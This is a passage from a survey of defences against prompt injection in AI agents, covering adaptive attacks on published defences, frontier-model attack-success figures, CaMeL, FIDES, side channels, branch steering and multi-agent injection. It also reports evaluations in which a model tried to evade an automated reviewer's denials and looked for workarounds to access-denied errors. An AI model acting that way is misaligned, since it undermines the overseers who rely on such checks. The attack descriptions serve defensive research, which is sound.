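All four methods teach by example. Supervised and preference training reduce the average error over attacks that somebody has already written, but a guarantee would have to cover the worst text that anybody could write. Training against an automated attacker narrows the gap by searching for bad cases. Let L(θ, t, a) be the loss when a model with parameters θ does task t and reads attack a. The training then looks for

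min over θ of the average over t of [ max over a in S of L(θ, t, a) ],

where S is the set of attacks that the automated attacker can find. A security guarantee needs the maximum over all possible texts. That maximum is at least as large, and nobody can compute it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰ different texts of just 50 tokens.

Training also cannot reduce the probability of a harmful call to zero, because a language model gives every next token some probability. This would hardly matter if the chance were one in a trillion for every input, but developers can measure it only on inputs that they or their automated attacks have tried.

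### Attacks designed for the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences using knowledge of how each one worked. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop users from extracting forbidden content. For most of them, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero.

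The automated attacks repeatedly proposed candidate texts, ran them against the defended model, scored how close each came to the goal, and used the scores to propose better ones. Some used gradients, which show how changing each token would alter the model's output. In others, a second model learned to write attacks by reinforcement learning, or a language model repeatedly rewrote the best candidates. The researchers also recruited human attackers.

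Attack success rates exceeded 90% against most of the twelve defences, according to results listed by Narisetty and colleagues. They exceeded 95% against spotlighting, which marks untrusted text, and sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the data. They exceeded 90% against two commercial-style detectors, PromptGuard and Model Armor. Human attackers reached 100%. The success rate against Meta-SecAlign, SecAlign's successor, was 96%, although its developers had measured 0.5% on a fixed set of attacks. The tests differed, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. A success here means that the search eventually found a text that worked, so 96% is not the chance that any single attempt succeeds.

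Other attacks had given similar results for StruQ and SecAlign. Narisetty and colleagues report that Jia and colleagues used a gradient-guided search to raise attack success against StruQ to nearly 100% on one benchmark and 80–100% on another. For SecAlign, the figures were 88% and 46%. Even without such a search, existing attacks succeeded 68% and 75% of the time on the same two benchmarks against GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained with the instruction hierarchy.

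Gradient attacks require the model's weights, which outsiders do not have for Claude or GPT. This gives commercial models only limited protection, because the human attackers did not need gradients.

Later results support the paper's argument about testing, but not a forecast that every model will fail nine times out of ten, because the defences tested were mostly academic methods on smaller models and attackers could keep trying until something worked. Frontier models have since become much harder to attack successfully within a few attempts.

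### Results for frontier models

Developers publish their own results in system cards, the reports on safety tests that accompany a new model. The usual historical baseline is Claude Opus 4.5, whose failure rate rose from 4.7% at one attempt to 63.0% at a hundred. Narisetty and colleagues attribute these figures to adaptive red-teaming of coding agents, in which an attacker revises its text after each failure. But The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes them to a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, and gives rates as high as 92% for models such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 lists a Gray Swan benchmark for tool use and an adaptive coding test under separate headings in its table of contents. The Gray Swan benchmark is very probably the source, because the comparison that contains these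 figures also includes the rival models.

Several accounts reproduce the figures for later Claude models. Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the passage on Opus 5 and its competitors. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) adds details of the tests. VentureBeat covers Opus 4.6 and, in a later article, Opus 4.8. OpenAI itself reported the figures for GPT-6 Astra.

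| Model | Test | Added safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, tool use | None reported | 4.7% in 1 attempt, 33.6% in 10, 63.0% in 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | Off | 17.8% in 1 attempt, 78.6% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | On | 57.1% in 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | Off | 7.03% in 1 attempt |
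| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | On | 2.09% in 1 attempt |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 1,130 fixed attacks | None reported | 0.2% in 1 attempt, 2.0% in 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | Off | 3.70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | On | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,130 fixed attacks | None reported | 20.0% in 15 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,810 fixed attacks | None reported | 27.0% in 15 attempts |
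| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 fixed attacks | On | 8.5% in 15 attempts |

The lowest attack success rates without added safeguards come from fixed attacks. Gray Swan collected its 1,810 attacks in public contests in early 2026, before Astra existed, so none were designed to defeat that model. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 0.5% of single attempts on the smaller fixed set and in 7.03% when an adaptive attacker targeted it as a coding agent, 14 times the rate. The fixed set also includes tasks other than coding, but Nasr and colleagues would predict a higher rate for adaptive attacks.

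The number of attempts also matters. The figures for Opus 5 on the fixed set stop at 15 attempts, but an attacker may be able to send a hundred emails. The 2.0% is presumably an average over the 28 scenarios in the set, as in OpenAI's version of the test. If so, it could mean that every scenario fails about 2% of the time, or that one fails 56% of the time and the other 27 never do. Someone deploying the model would need to know which is closer to the truth.

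The setting also has a large effect. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attack attempts in a constrained coding environment without added safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded. Opus 4.8, a later model, failed 7.03% of the time in a coding test. Either it was weaker than Opus 4.6 in this respect or it faced a stronger attacker, but these figures don't establish which.

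GPT-5.6 Sol failed 27.0% of the time on OpenAI's version of the Gray Swan set and 20.0% on Anthropic's, which suggests that OpenAI's was harder. Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% are therefore not directly comparable, though the difference between the sets looks too small to explain the whole gap. OpenAI also describes the version of Astra it tested as a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint", so components outside the model may explain some of its resistance.

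In OpenAI's internal test, which uses attacks by GPT-Red, the failure rate on indirect injections fell eighteenfold, from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra. On the Gray Swan attacks, it fell about threefold. The tests count failures differently, but if attempts were independent, Gray Swan's figures would still imply only a three- to fourfold improvement per attempt. The larger gain against GPT-Red is unsurprising because OpenAI had also used GPT-Red to train Astra, so the Gray Swan result is a better guide to attacks by outsiders.

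The two tests rank models differently. TechRepublic gives the internal failure rates of the two less capable GPT-5.6 variants, Terra and Luna, as 3.32% and 2.94%, slightly lower than Sol's. In the Anthropic comparison that Schneier quotes, the other GPT-5.6 variants are less robust than Sol.

Later Claude models appear to continue the improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed about as well as Opus 5 or better in every injection test included, without the safeguards that Anthropic adds in production. The card also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances, and that it refused malicious requests least often of the models tested. A model can thus become better at ignoring instructions in a document while becoming more willing to carry out harmful requests from its user.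 Cheaper models, which companies often choose for repetitive work, are also improving. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 resists injected instructions better than its predecessor.

Google's models are harder to compare because its card for Gemini 3, according to VentureBeat, gives no absolute attack success rates. Outsiders therefore depend on tests by others, such as the Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5.

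### How much of the protection comes from detectors

Some of the best results combine trained refusal with detectors. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on the 0% attack success rate in the browser test, which Anthropic obtained with a feature called auto mode switched on. According to The Space Lab, auto mode adds probes that look for injections in what Claude reads and a separate classifier that reviews risky actions before they run. Without these additions, attacks succeeded 3.70% of the time.

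Zero failures in 129 scenarios is also compatible with a true failure rate of 2 to 3%. The safeguards Anthropic added are detectors, so an attacker may be able to fool them too. In the tests of Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, safeguards only reduced the attacker's success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

### Leaks without a planted instruction

An agent can also disclose private data because it misunderstands its task. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software. The tasks combined ambiguous instructions with similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but each had a safe solution. Astra exfiltrated data in 4.3% of cases, compared with 14.1% for Sol. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult tasks, so these rates do not predict how often leaks happen in ordinary use.

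By default, users' agents also receive a confirmation policy listing the actions for which the model must first ask permission. With the policy, Sol's rate of data exfiltration fell to 8.8%, while Astra's was practically unchanged at 4.5%. But Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. A likely reason for the difference is that a purchase is easy to identify as needing approval, whereas a model that attaches the wrong file does not detect that it is disclosing anything. GPT-4o had a similar difficulty when its policy did not clearly cover a reworded request.

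### Whether injection can be solved

The laboratories are proud of these gains but do not claim to have eliminated prompt injection. When Opus 5 came out, Anthropic's Boris Cherny called it "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Space Lab notes that Anthropic has repeatedly described injection as an active security problem, partly because attackers adapt once they know a defence. OpenAI went further in a December 2025 statement quoted by Narisetty and colleagues, calling injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

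These positions are compatible because Cherny's claim is about how often a model fails, while OpenAI's is about whether failures can be eliminated. A failure rate of 0.2% per attempt may be acceptable for an agent that drafts replies for a person to check, but it is harder to accept for one that processes thousands of messages from strangers and can send files without approval.

### The case for refusal

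Refusal protects an agent even when nobody has written a policy for the task, because a trained model has the same disposition to refuse exfiltration in every task. An allow-list is of little use to a general assistant when nobody can list in advance where it will need to send data.

A model can also judge what a message means. Suppose a user asks an agent to send the quarterly accounts to an outside accountant, but an attacker has planted an instruction in one of the spreadsheets to send the payroll file too. The accountant is an approved recipient, so a destination check would allow the message. A model may detect that the user never mentioned the payroll. A monitor could make the same distinction only if somebody had labelled the files and written a rule about who may receive them.

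The same ability helps with tools that a policy does not cover. If a company connects a calendar to its agent, an invitation to an outside address becomes a new way to send text out. A monitor that denies everything by default blocks such invitations, including legitimate ones, until somebody writes a rule, while one that blocks only known sinks lets them through. The model can treat a secret in an invitation much as it would treat one in an email, without a policy update.

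Refusal also reduces the number of harmful calls that other defences have to catch. In the adaptive coding test, the safeguards around Opus 4.8 stopped only about 70% of the attacks that had succeeded against the model alone, so the number that got through still depended on how often the model complied. Refusal adds a good deal of protection when a monitor's policy has gaps, but none against calls already forbidden by an exact monitor that covers every route.

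Training also affects what a model does after a monitor has blocked it, which Rahman and Kim's one-step trials could not test. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a feature called Auto-review, in which a second model checks certain commands before they run. OpenAI started each test just after Auto-review had denied an action and recorded what the agent did next. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs, mostly by submitting a similar command again. It exploited a gap in a badly configured reviewer in 0.3% of runs. Astra neither tried to get around a denial nor exploited a gap in the reviewer.

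Obstacles in the environment, such as an access-denied error, were a harder test. Sol looked for a way around them in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI notes that the stakes in most of these cases were low and that it had switched off its system-level controls. Still, looking for workarounds is dangerous where a monitor leaves a route uncovered.

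## CaMeL: a program written before untrusted data is read

With trained refusal, the model that reads the attacker's text also chooses the next tool call. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, which splits these jobs between two language models. One writes a program from the user's request alone, before the agent opens any email or web page. The other, which has no tools, extracts values from untrusted text when the program needs them. Planted text can therefore change a value but cannot add a step to the program. Before each tool call, CaMeL checks whether its policy allows the values to go where the call would send them. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with 629 injection test cases, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

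### The dual-model pattern

CaMeL builds on a design that Willison proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). It divides the assistant into two language models and a controller, which is ordinary software. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The controller gives the privileged model only the names of stored values, never their content. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the work proceeds as follows:

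1. The privileged model asks for the latest email, and the controller stores it as $VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller inserts the email's text and passes the request to the quarantined model.
3. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2 and tells the privileged model only that it is ready.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

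Instructions in the email reach only the quarantined model, which cannot act on them. Willison allows one exception, in which the controller may pass on an answer that it can check completely, such as one category from a fixed list, because such an answer cannot contain a further instruction.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad", partly because a single programming mistake could let untrusted text reach the privileged model. Two years later, the CaMeL paper identified a gap that would remain even without such a mistake.

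### Sending Bob a document

In the paper's example, which Willison reproduces in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), the user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The user adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the document's name.

Under the dual-model pattern, the quarantined model has to find the address in the notes. An attacker who can write in the notes can plant an instruction to return a different address. The document then goes to the attacker, even though the privileged model chose the right steps. The pattern protects the control flow (which tools run, and in what order) but not the data flow (which values pass from one step to the next).

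In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan in a restricted version of Python. For this request, the program would look roughly like this:

```
notes = find_meeting_notes()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", notes)
title = ask_quarantined_model("Find the document Bob wants", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

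An interpreter, which is also ordinary software, runs the program and tags every value. One tag records the value's sources, and another records its readers, the people who may see it. A value computed from others inherits their tags, so the address and the title are both tagged as coming from the notes. The CaMeL paper calls these tags capabilities, although they describe data, whereas Hardy's capabilities gave a program permission to use a file.

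Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the policy for that tool. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes these policies as Python functions that receive the call, its arguments and their tags, and return either allow or deny, with a reason. One policy from the banking tasks allows a password change only if the new password came from a trusted source.

Suppose that only the user and Bob may read the document, and that the policy for sending email requires every recipient to be among the readers of whatever the email contains. Text planted in the notes could then have the following effects:

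| Planted text | Effect on the program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to send the payroll file as well | None, because the program has no such step | No extra email |
| A false address for Bob | Changes the recipient | The policy denies the email, because the new recipient is not a reader of the document |
| The payroll file's name in place of the document's | Changes which file the program fetches | The policy denies the email unless Bob may read the payroll |
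| The name of another file that Bob may read | Changes which file the program fetches | Bob receives the wrong file |

In the last case the agent makes a mistake, but nobody sees anything they were not entitled to see.

In a similar example, Willison uses a simpler rule that allows an email only to a trusted recipient and otherwise asks the user. That rule would also stop the legitimate email to Bob, because his real address comes from the notes too. The reader rule allows it if Bob already has access to the document. But people often ask for a document because they don't have access to it, and the user would then have to approve the email under either rule.

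### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the CaMeL paper, defines the guarantee in two parts. Control-flow integrity means the agent stays within a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as the descriptions of its tools. An agent is "CaMeL-secure" under a policy S if it has control-flow integrity and the interpreter enforces S on every tool call. Without a policy, the agent has only control-flow integrity and could send Bob's document to any address the attacker planted.

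Untrusted data can still affect which of the program's existing steps run. If the program sends urgent messages to the user's phone and files the rest, a sender can influence which of the two happens but cannot add a third action.

In the two-factor formula, the attacker's text cannot raise the probability that the privileged model proposes a call, because that model never reads the text. The policy handles planned calls that have received bad values.

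The guarantee has four main assumptions:

- The user's request contains no planted text. Willison points out that somebody could trick a user into pasting some in.
- The tags are correct when data enters the system. Narisetty and colleagues found this underspecified in every system of this kind that they surveyed, because somebody has to decide which email header, passage or other agent counts as trusted.
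- The interpreter tracks the tags without gaps.
- The policies forbid the leak.

The quarantined model is outside the trusted base, so the guarantee holds even if an attacker completely controls its output. The privileged model can still write a bad program by mistake, and the policies then have to block any harmful actions that result.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) notes that CaMeL has no soundness theorem, which would prove mathematically that the interpreter enforces what it is meant to enforce. CaMeL's designers called formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work. The guarantee therefore rests on an argument from the system's design and depends on the implementation being correct.

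### What the protection costs

The 77% completion rate comes from tests under attack with OpenAI's o3 model. According to Narisetty and colleagues, no injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded in those tests. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a completion rate of 67%, which probably comes from an earlier version of the CaMeL paper.

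Some of the extra computation may be avoidable, because extracting an address is easier than writing a program. Willison notes that the quarantined model could be smaller and run on the user's machine. The company that hosts the privileged model would then never see the contents of the user's files.

The loss of 7 percentage points has two causes, which later experiments help to separate. The first is planning without seeing the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured its effect by running CaMeL without policies on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which a team of agents answers questions about industrial equipment. When every agent ran CaMeL, the success rate fell by an average of 21.6 points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, it fell by 13.4 points. These losses are larger than CaMeL's original 7 points, but a team of agents has more plans that can go wrong.

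The second cost comes from the policies. Garby and colleagues report that switching them on halves CaMeL's utility on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies on all 97 tasks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. Their comparison with their own system gives these counts for CaMeL:

| Tasks | Total | Completed | Blocked by a policy (at least) |
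|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 21 | 6 | 6 |
| Banking | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| Travel | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| Workspace | 40 | 28 | 5 |
| All | 97 | 49 | 17 |

The low completion rate is partly due to the model, which in 22 tasks wrote a program that did not do what the user wanted. The blocked tasks matter more here because no attacker was involved. Blocking was most frequent in banking, where a legitimate request may take its values from untrusted data. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, for example, the recipient and the amount come from a file, and a policy that requires both to be trusted will block the payment.

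AgentDojo's attacks predate CaMeL, so their failure is only weak evidence that CaMeL would withstand adaptive attackers. The design gives good reason to expect that such attackers could not add steps to a program. They would be more likely to look for harmful values that the policies allow.

### Why tasks fail

Most failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined occurred because the program was fixed before the agent had seen any data. An ordinary agent can run another search when it discovers it needs one, but CaMeL can do so only if the privileged model anticipated the need and wrote a branch for it.

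Some tasks are therefore a poor fit for CaMeL, however good the model is. For example, the privileged model cannot write down the steps in advance when the agent has to follow installation instructions on a website. Even when it can plan the steps, the data the agent reads may still have to determine a consequential action. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of reading an email and, if it is a meeting request, adding the meeting to the calendar. In such cases, CaMeL asks the user to approve the action.

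The privileged model also has to write code that handles each tool's output without seeing an example. If the documentation doesn't describe the output format, the code may look for a field that doesn't exist. Like CaMeL's original developers, Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to every tool before CaMeL was usable. A developer only has to do this small job once for each set of tools.

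A less obvious failure occurred in several AssetOpsBench runs. When an agent could not find the data a program had requested, it returned data for a similar machine or a nearby period instead. The program had no check for this, so it continued as if it had received the data it requested.

### Side channels

CaMeL's tags follow values, but information can also escape through a program's behaviour. Tallam and Miller give the example of a loop that fetches a harmless web page once for every unit of a secret number. No request contains the number, but anyone who can read the site's access log can find it by counting the requests. Errors can also leak information. If an error stops the program only when a secret meets some condition, an observer can tell whether the condition was true from whether the next request arrives.

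CaMeL's designers demonstrated two such side channels against their own system, including one in which an attacker triggers the error. Garby and colleagues describe another in the outer loop that reruns a task after its program fails. The interpreter does not track information that passes through this loop. Each run can reveal one bit, whether a policy blocked the attempt, so repeated runs can reveal a whole secret. Twenty bits are enough to identify a six-digit code. Garby and colleagues also found that the tags can miss information revealed by a branch that the program did not take.

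These leaks are harder to exploit than an ordinary injection because the attacker cannot write the program. The attacker needs the privileged model to write one whose visible behaviour depends on the secret, or must manipulate the quarantined model so that the program fails selectively. It is unclear how often ordinary requests lead to such programs.

Tallam and Miller suggest limiting loops whose length depends on private data, combining repeated requests into one, and handling errors the same way as successful results. They did not test whether these changes close the channels or how many legitimate tasks they would prevent.

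### False answers, policies and approvals

CaMeL controls actions, so it does not stop a poisoned document from producing a false summary. This kind of harm is explicitly outside its aims. But a misleading answer can also lead to a leak. Willison describes an attack in which the attacker uses planted text to tell the assistant to encode the private text in its prompt and promise the user a funny picture if they paste the result into a certain website. The user then sends the data out, so there is no tool call for a policy to check.

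Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. Nikolaou and colleagues count 28 policies for state-changing tools in AgentDojo's four simulated settings, plus rules for tagging the output of 46 other functions. Tallam and Miller expect companies with hundreds of tools to accumulate duplicate and inconsistent rules. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, writes that he struggles to think through such policies himself and is nervous about leaving them to users.

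If a policy denies a call, the system can ask the user to approve it. CaMeL's designers warn that users may tire of these requests and start approving everything. In the run by Nikolaou and colleagues, if each blocked task had led to a request, the user would have seen one in at least 17 of 97 harmless tasks, or about one in six. The user might then mistake a request to send Bob's document to an unfamiliar address for a routine one.

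### Proposals for companies

Tallam and Miller, who work at a security company, propose several additions to make CaMeL practical for businesses. One filter would screen the user's request for planted text, and another would check the agent's answers for suspicious instructions. Both address gaps in CaMeL's coverage, but they have the usual weaknesses of detectors and would not extend CaMeL's guarantee.

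Tallam and Miller propose reducing the number of approvals by dividing actions into three levels of risk. Reading public or openly shared data would need only a basic check, changes within the user's own environment might need a quick confirmation, and sending email or money would need the full policy check and a stronger form of approval. A company would have to assign the levels carefully, because even fetching a web page can send data out.

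They also suggest storing programs for common requests and replacing the quarantined model with ordinary code where the data has a fixed format. According to their internal tests, this can reduce token use and delay by up to 50%, but they publish no details of the tests and no measurements of security.

### Checking the program before it runs

CaMeL's program is written before any tool runs, so software can inspect it while there are no actions to undo. CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues built, converts the program into a simplified map of every path it could take. A standard verification tool then checks whether any path breaks a rule, such as one that requires approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. If one does, the privileged model receives a description of the problem and tries to repair the program.

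CaMeLoT could express 22 of the 28 AgentDojo policies. It also allows rules about the order of steps, which CaMeL's own policies cannot naturally express. In a test, CaMeLoT caught all seven deliberately unsafe programs, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues expected this result because they had chosen rules that went beyond CaMeL's abilities.

The advantage is smaller for preventing exfiltration. Who may read a file is often unknown until the agent opens it, so CaMeLoT leaves the rules about readers to CaMeL. In Bob's case, CaMeL would still have to make the decisive check when the program was about to send the email.

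Garby and colleagues addressed the missing proof instead. They designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label, and used a proof-checking system to verify that its interpreter tracks those labels soundly. Attacks on an agent they wrote in LLMbda succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With its checks always on, the agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. This suggests that policies need not greatly reduce the number of banking tasks an agent completes, although one set of tasks is limited evidence.

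### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee applies to one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that it can fail when several protected agents work together. They asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of some job applications on Slack. The database of applications contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The attack proceeded in three steps:

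1. A database agent returned the applications. Its program was unaffected.
2. The coordinating agent had them summarised and inserted the result into a request to a third agent, which handled notifications. Its program was unaffected too.
3. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user. Its privileged model read the planted instruction and wrote a program that also sent the email.

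The data had lost its untrusted status as it passed between agents, much as the read-only restriction disappeared in the invoice example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, some user request creates this problem in every such hierarchy with at least one untrusted source.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels for communicating. One carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool. The other carries the data with its tags, and the receiving agent's privileged model never sees it. They tested this on a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, with 949 attacks per model and no policies:

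| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

All the attacks that succeeded in the middle column used the weakness that multi-CaMeL removes. The 0.2% probably understates the danger, because the attacks were fixed in advance and were not designed to exploit the hand-off between agents. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, but that result probably overstates its security for the same reason. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that stronger, adaptive attacks have succeeded against every frontier model tested in a large public competition.

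On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL reduced task success by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models. A developer who already accepts CaMeL's drawbacks therefore has little reason to omit the separate channel.

### Agents that operate a computer

Planning in advance is harder for an agent that controls a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, because it normally decides each action after seeing the result of the last. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a program with branches for the situations it might meet. A quarantined vision model checks the screen to answer questions such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and the program follows the corresponding branch. These programs contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo.

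On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, the protected agent retained up to 57% of the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. Of the 109 automatically scored tasks that Claude had solved without protection, the protected version solved 62 within five attempts but only 31, or 28%, on the first. Foerster and colleagues limited the unprotected agent to 15 steps per task to save time and money, and it scored 37.7%, well below its published result of 58.1% with 50 steps.

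The protected version of UI-TARS, a smaller open model, did slightly worse than the original on the first attempt. Its overall score was higher, at 29.0% compared with 24.4%, but the 29.0% allowed three attempts.

Token use was 1.88 times that of an unprotected agent, a lower ratio than in CaMeL's original tests. For a variant based on FIDES, a related system that calls the planning model again at every step, the ratio was 29.6.

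The protected agent remains vulnerable to an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Many of its programs include a branch that closes cookie banners. An attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like such a banner. When the program queries the vision model for where to click, the model returns the advertisement's position. The agent ends up on the attacker's website, even though every step it took was in its program.

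Policies like those that protect Bob's document are difficult to apply here. A call to send an email specifies the recipient, but a click specifies only a position on the screen, and a click at the same position might log in, delete a file or open a malicious site. Foerster and colleagues therefore ran their agent without policies and tried two other checks. The first compared the vision model's answer with the page's underlying code, which exposed simple advertisements but not more elaborate ones. The second used another model to confirm the answer, but the researchers defeated this check by altering the advertisement's pixels. They suggest combining the program with a sandbox in the browser, where policies could apply to the web request that a click produces.

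## FIDES: labels that follow secret and untrusted data

CaMeL tags the values in a program that the privileged model has written in advance. FIDES, a system built at Microsoft, applies similar tags to an ordinary agent, which chooses each step after seeing the result of the last (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). It records who may read the data the agent has seen and whether an outsider could have written it, and checks this record before each tool call. With the checks on, no attack in the AgentDojo benchmark violated the researchers' policies. Using OpenAI's o1 model, FIDES completed about 61% of the benchmark's legitimate tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent.

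### Label arithmetic

Each piece of data carries a label with two parts. The first records integrity: data is untrusted if an attacker could have written it, and trusted otherwise. The second is the set of people who may read the data. When the agent derives something from two items x and y, the result is trusted only if both items are, and its permitted readers are

R(x) ∩ R(y),

the people who may read both. A summary of two documents could reveal the contents of either, so it may go only to someone entitled to both.

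Nobody can reliably tell from a model's answer which parts of the context window the model used, so FIDES assumes it used everything and gives each answer the combined label of the whole context.

Suppose that Ana asks her agent to summarise her two latest emails. Ben, a colleague, has written to her about the prices the company is willing to pay. Dora, a supplier, has written to Ana and Ben about a delivery, and has hidden an instruction in her email to send her a copy of everything the agent has read. The permitted readers of an email are its sender and recipients, and the company treats mail from its own staff as trusted. The labels then develop as follows:

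| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | Trusted | Everyone |
| Ben's email | Trusted | Ana, Ben |
| Context after Ben's email | Trusted | Ana, Ben |
| Dora's email | Untrusted | Ana, Ben, Dora |
| Context after both emails | Untrusted | Ana, Ben |
| Message the model writes to Dora | Untrusted | Ana, Ben |

Before the email tool runs, FIDES checks that every recipient is among the message's permitted readers. Dora is not one of them, so the call fails, even though the model has followed her instruction. The same message could go to Ben, who was allowed to read both emails.

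The reader rule limits who can receive the data, but an attacker can still cause a message to be sent. Costa and colleagues therefore add a second rule that allows a consequential action only if the context is trusted. A company can require both rules for a tool or accept either. If it requires both, even the message to Ben is blocked, because Dora's text was in the context when the model wrote the message. If it accepts either, the agent can send secret data to someone outside the permitted set, but only when no untrusted text has influenced the decision, so the user presumably intended the message.

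### Encodings and fragments

If Dora asked for the prices in French, in Base64 or as the first letters of a poem, the message's label would be the same, because it depends on what the model had read before writing the message, and the check ignores the wording. Sending the prices in fragments, as Lan and colleagues did with a token, would not help her either, because each fragment would have the same two permitted readers. Rahman and Kim's content check, by contrast, missed encodings that its designers had not foreseen.

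A destination allow-list also works for any encoding, but it allows or blocks a destination regardless of what data is sent. Labels can distinguish between two messages to the same person. For example, an agent that has read only Dora's email may write to her about her delivery, but it may no longer do so once it has also read Ben's email.

The protection depends on overestimating what a message contains. FIDES treats everything the model writes after reading Ben's email as containing the prices, even if the model writes only "Thank you".

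### Label creep

This overestimate grows over a long task. Each new document can shrink the set of permitted readers but never enlarge it, and a single untrusted email makes the context untrusted for the rest of the run. This is called label creep. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls it label explosion and describes the end point, where every piece of data is labelled "everything" and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

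Costa and colleagues measured the effect of label creep by adding labels and policies to an ordinary agent that had no way to limit it. With GPT-4o and no attacks, the agent's completion rate on AgentDojo's Slack tasks fell from 93.3% to 20.0%.

FIDES reduces label creep by hiding data from the model that plans the task. If a tool returns something that would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. It does this field by field, so the planner may still see an email's date when the subject and body are hidden. To post three emails to Slack, the planner only has to pass the variable to the posting tool. The decision to post remains trusted because no untrusted text influenced it, and the emails keep their own labels.

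Some tasks require a model to read the hidden text. The planner can send it to a second model that has no tools, as in Willison's dual-model pattern. The answer goes into another variable, which inherits the text's label. Unlike in CaMeL, the planner can also read a variable directly, but the context then takes on the variable's label.

A further option is to restrict the form of the answer. The planner can require a yes or no, or one item from a fixed list, and FIDES records this type in the label. A policy may then let the planner read a yes or no that came from an untrusted email without blocking later actions, because a single bit cannot contain an instruction. Consider the task of adding a meeting to the calendar if an email requests one, for which CaMeL needs the user's approval. FIDES could do it in four steps:

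1. The tool-less model answers whether the email requests a meeting, with yes or no as the only options.
2. The planner reads the answer.
3. If it is yes, the tool-less model extracts the details into a variable.
4. The planner passes the variable to the calendar tool.

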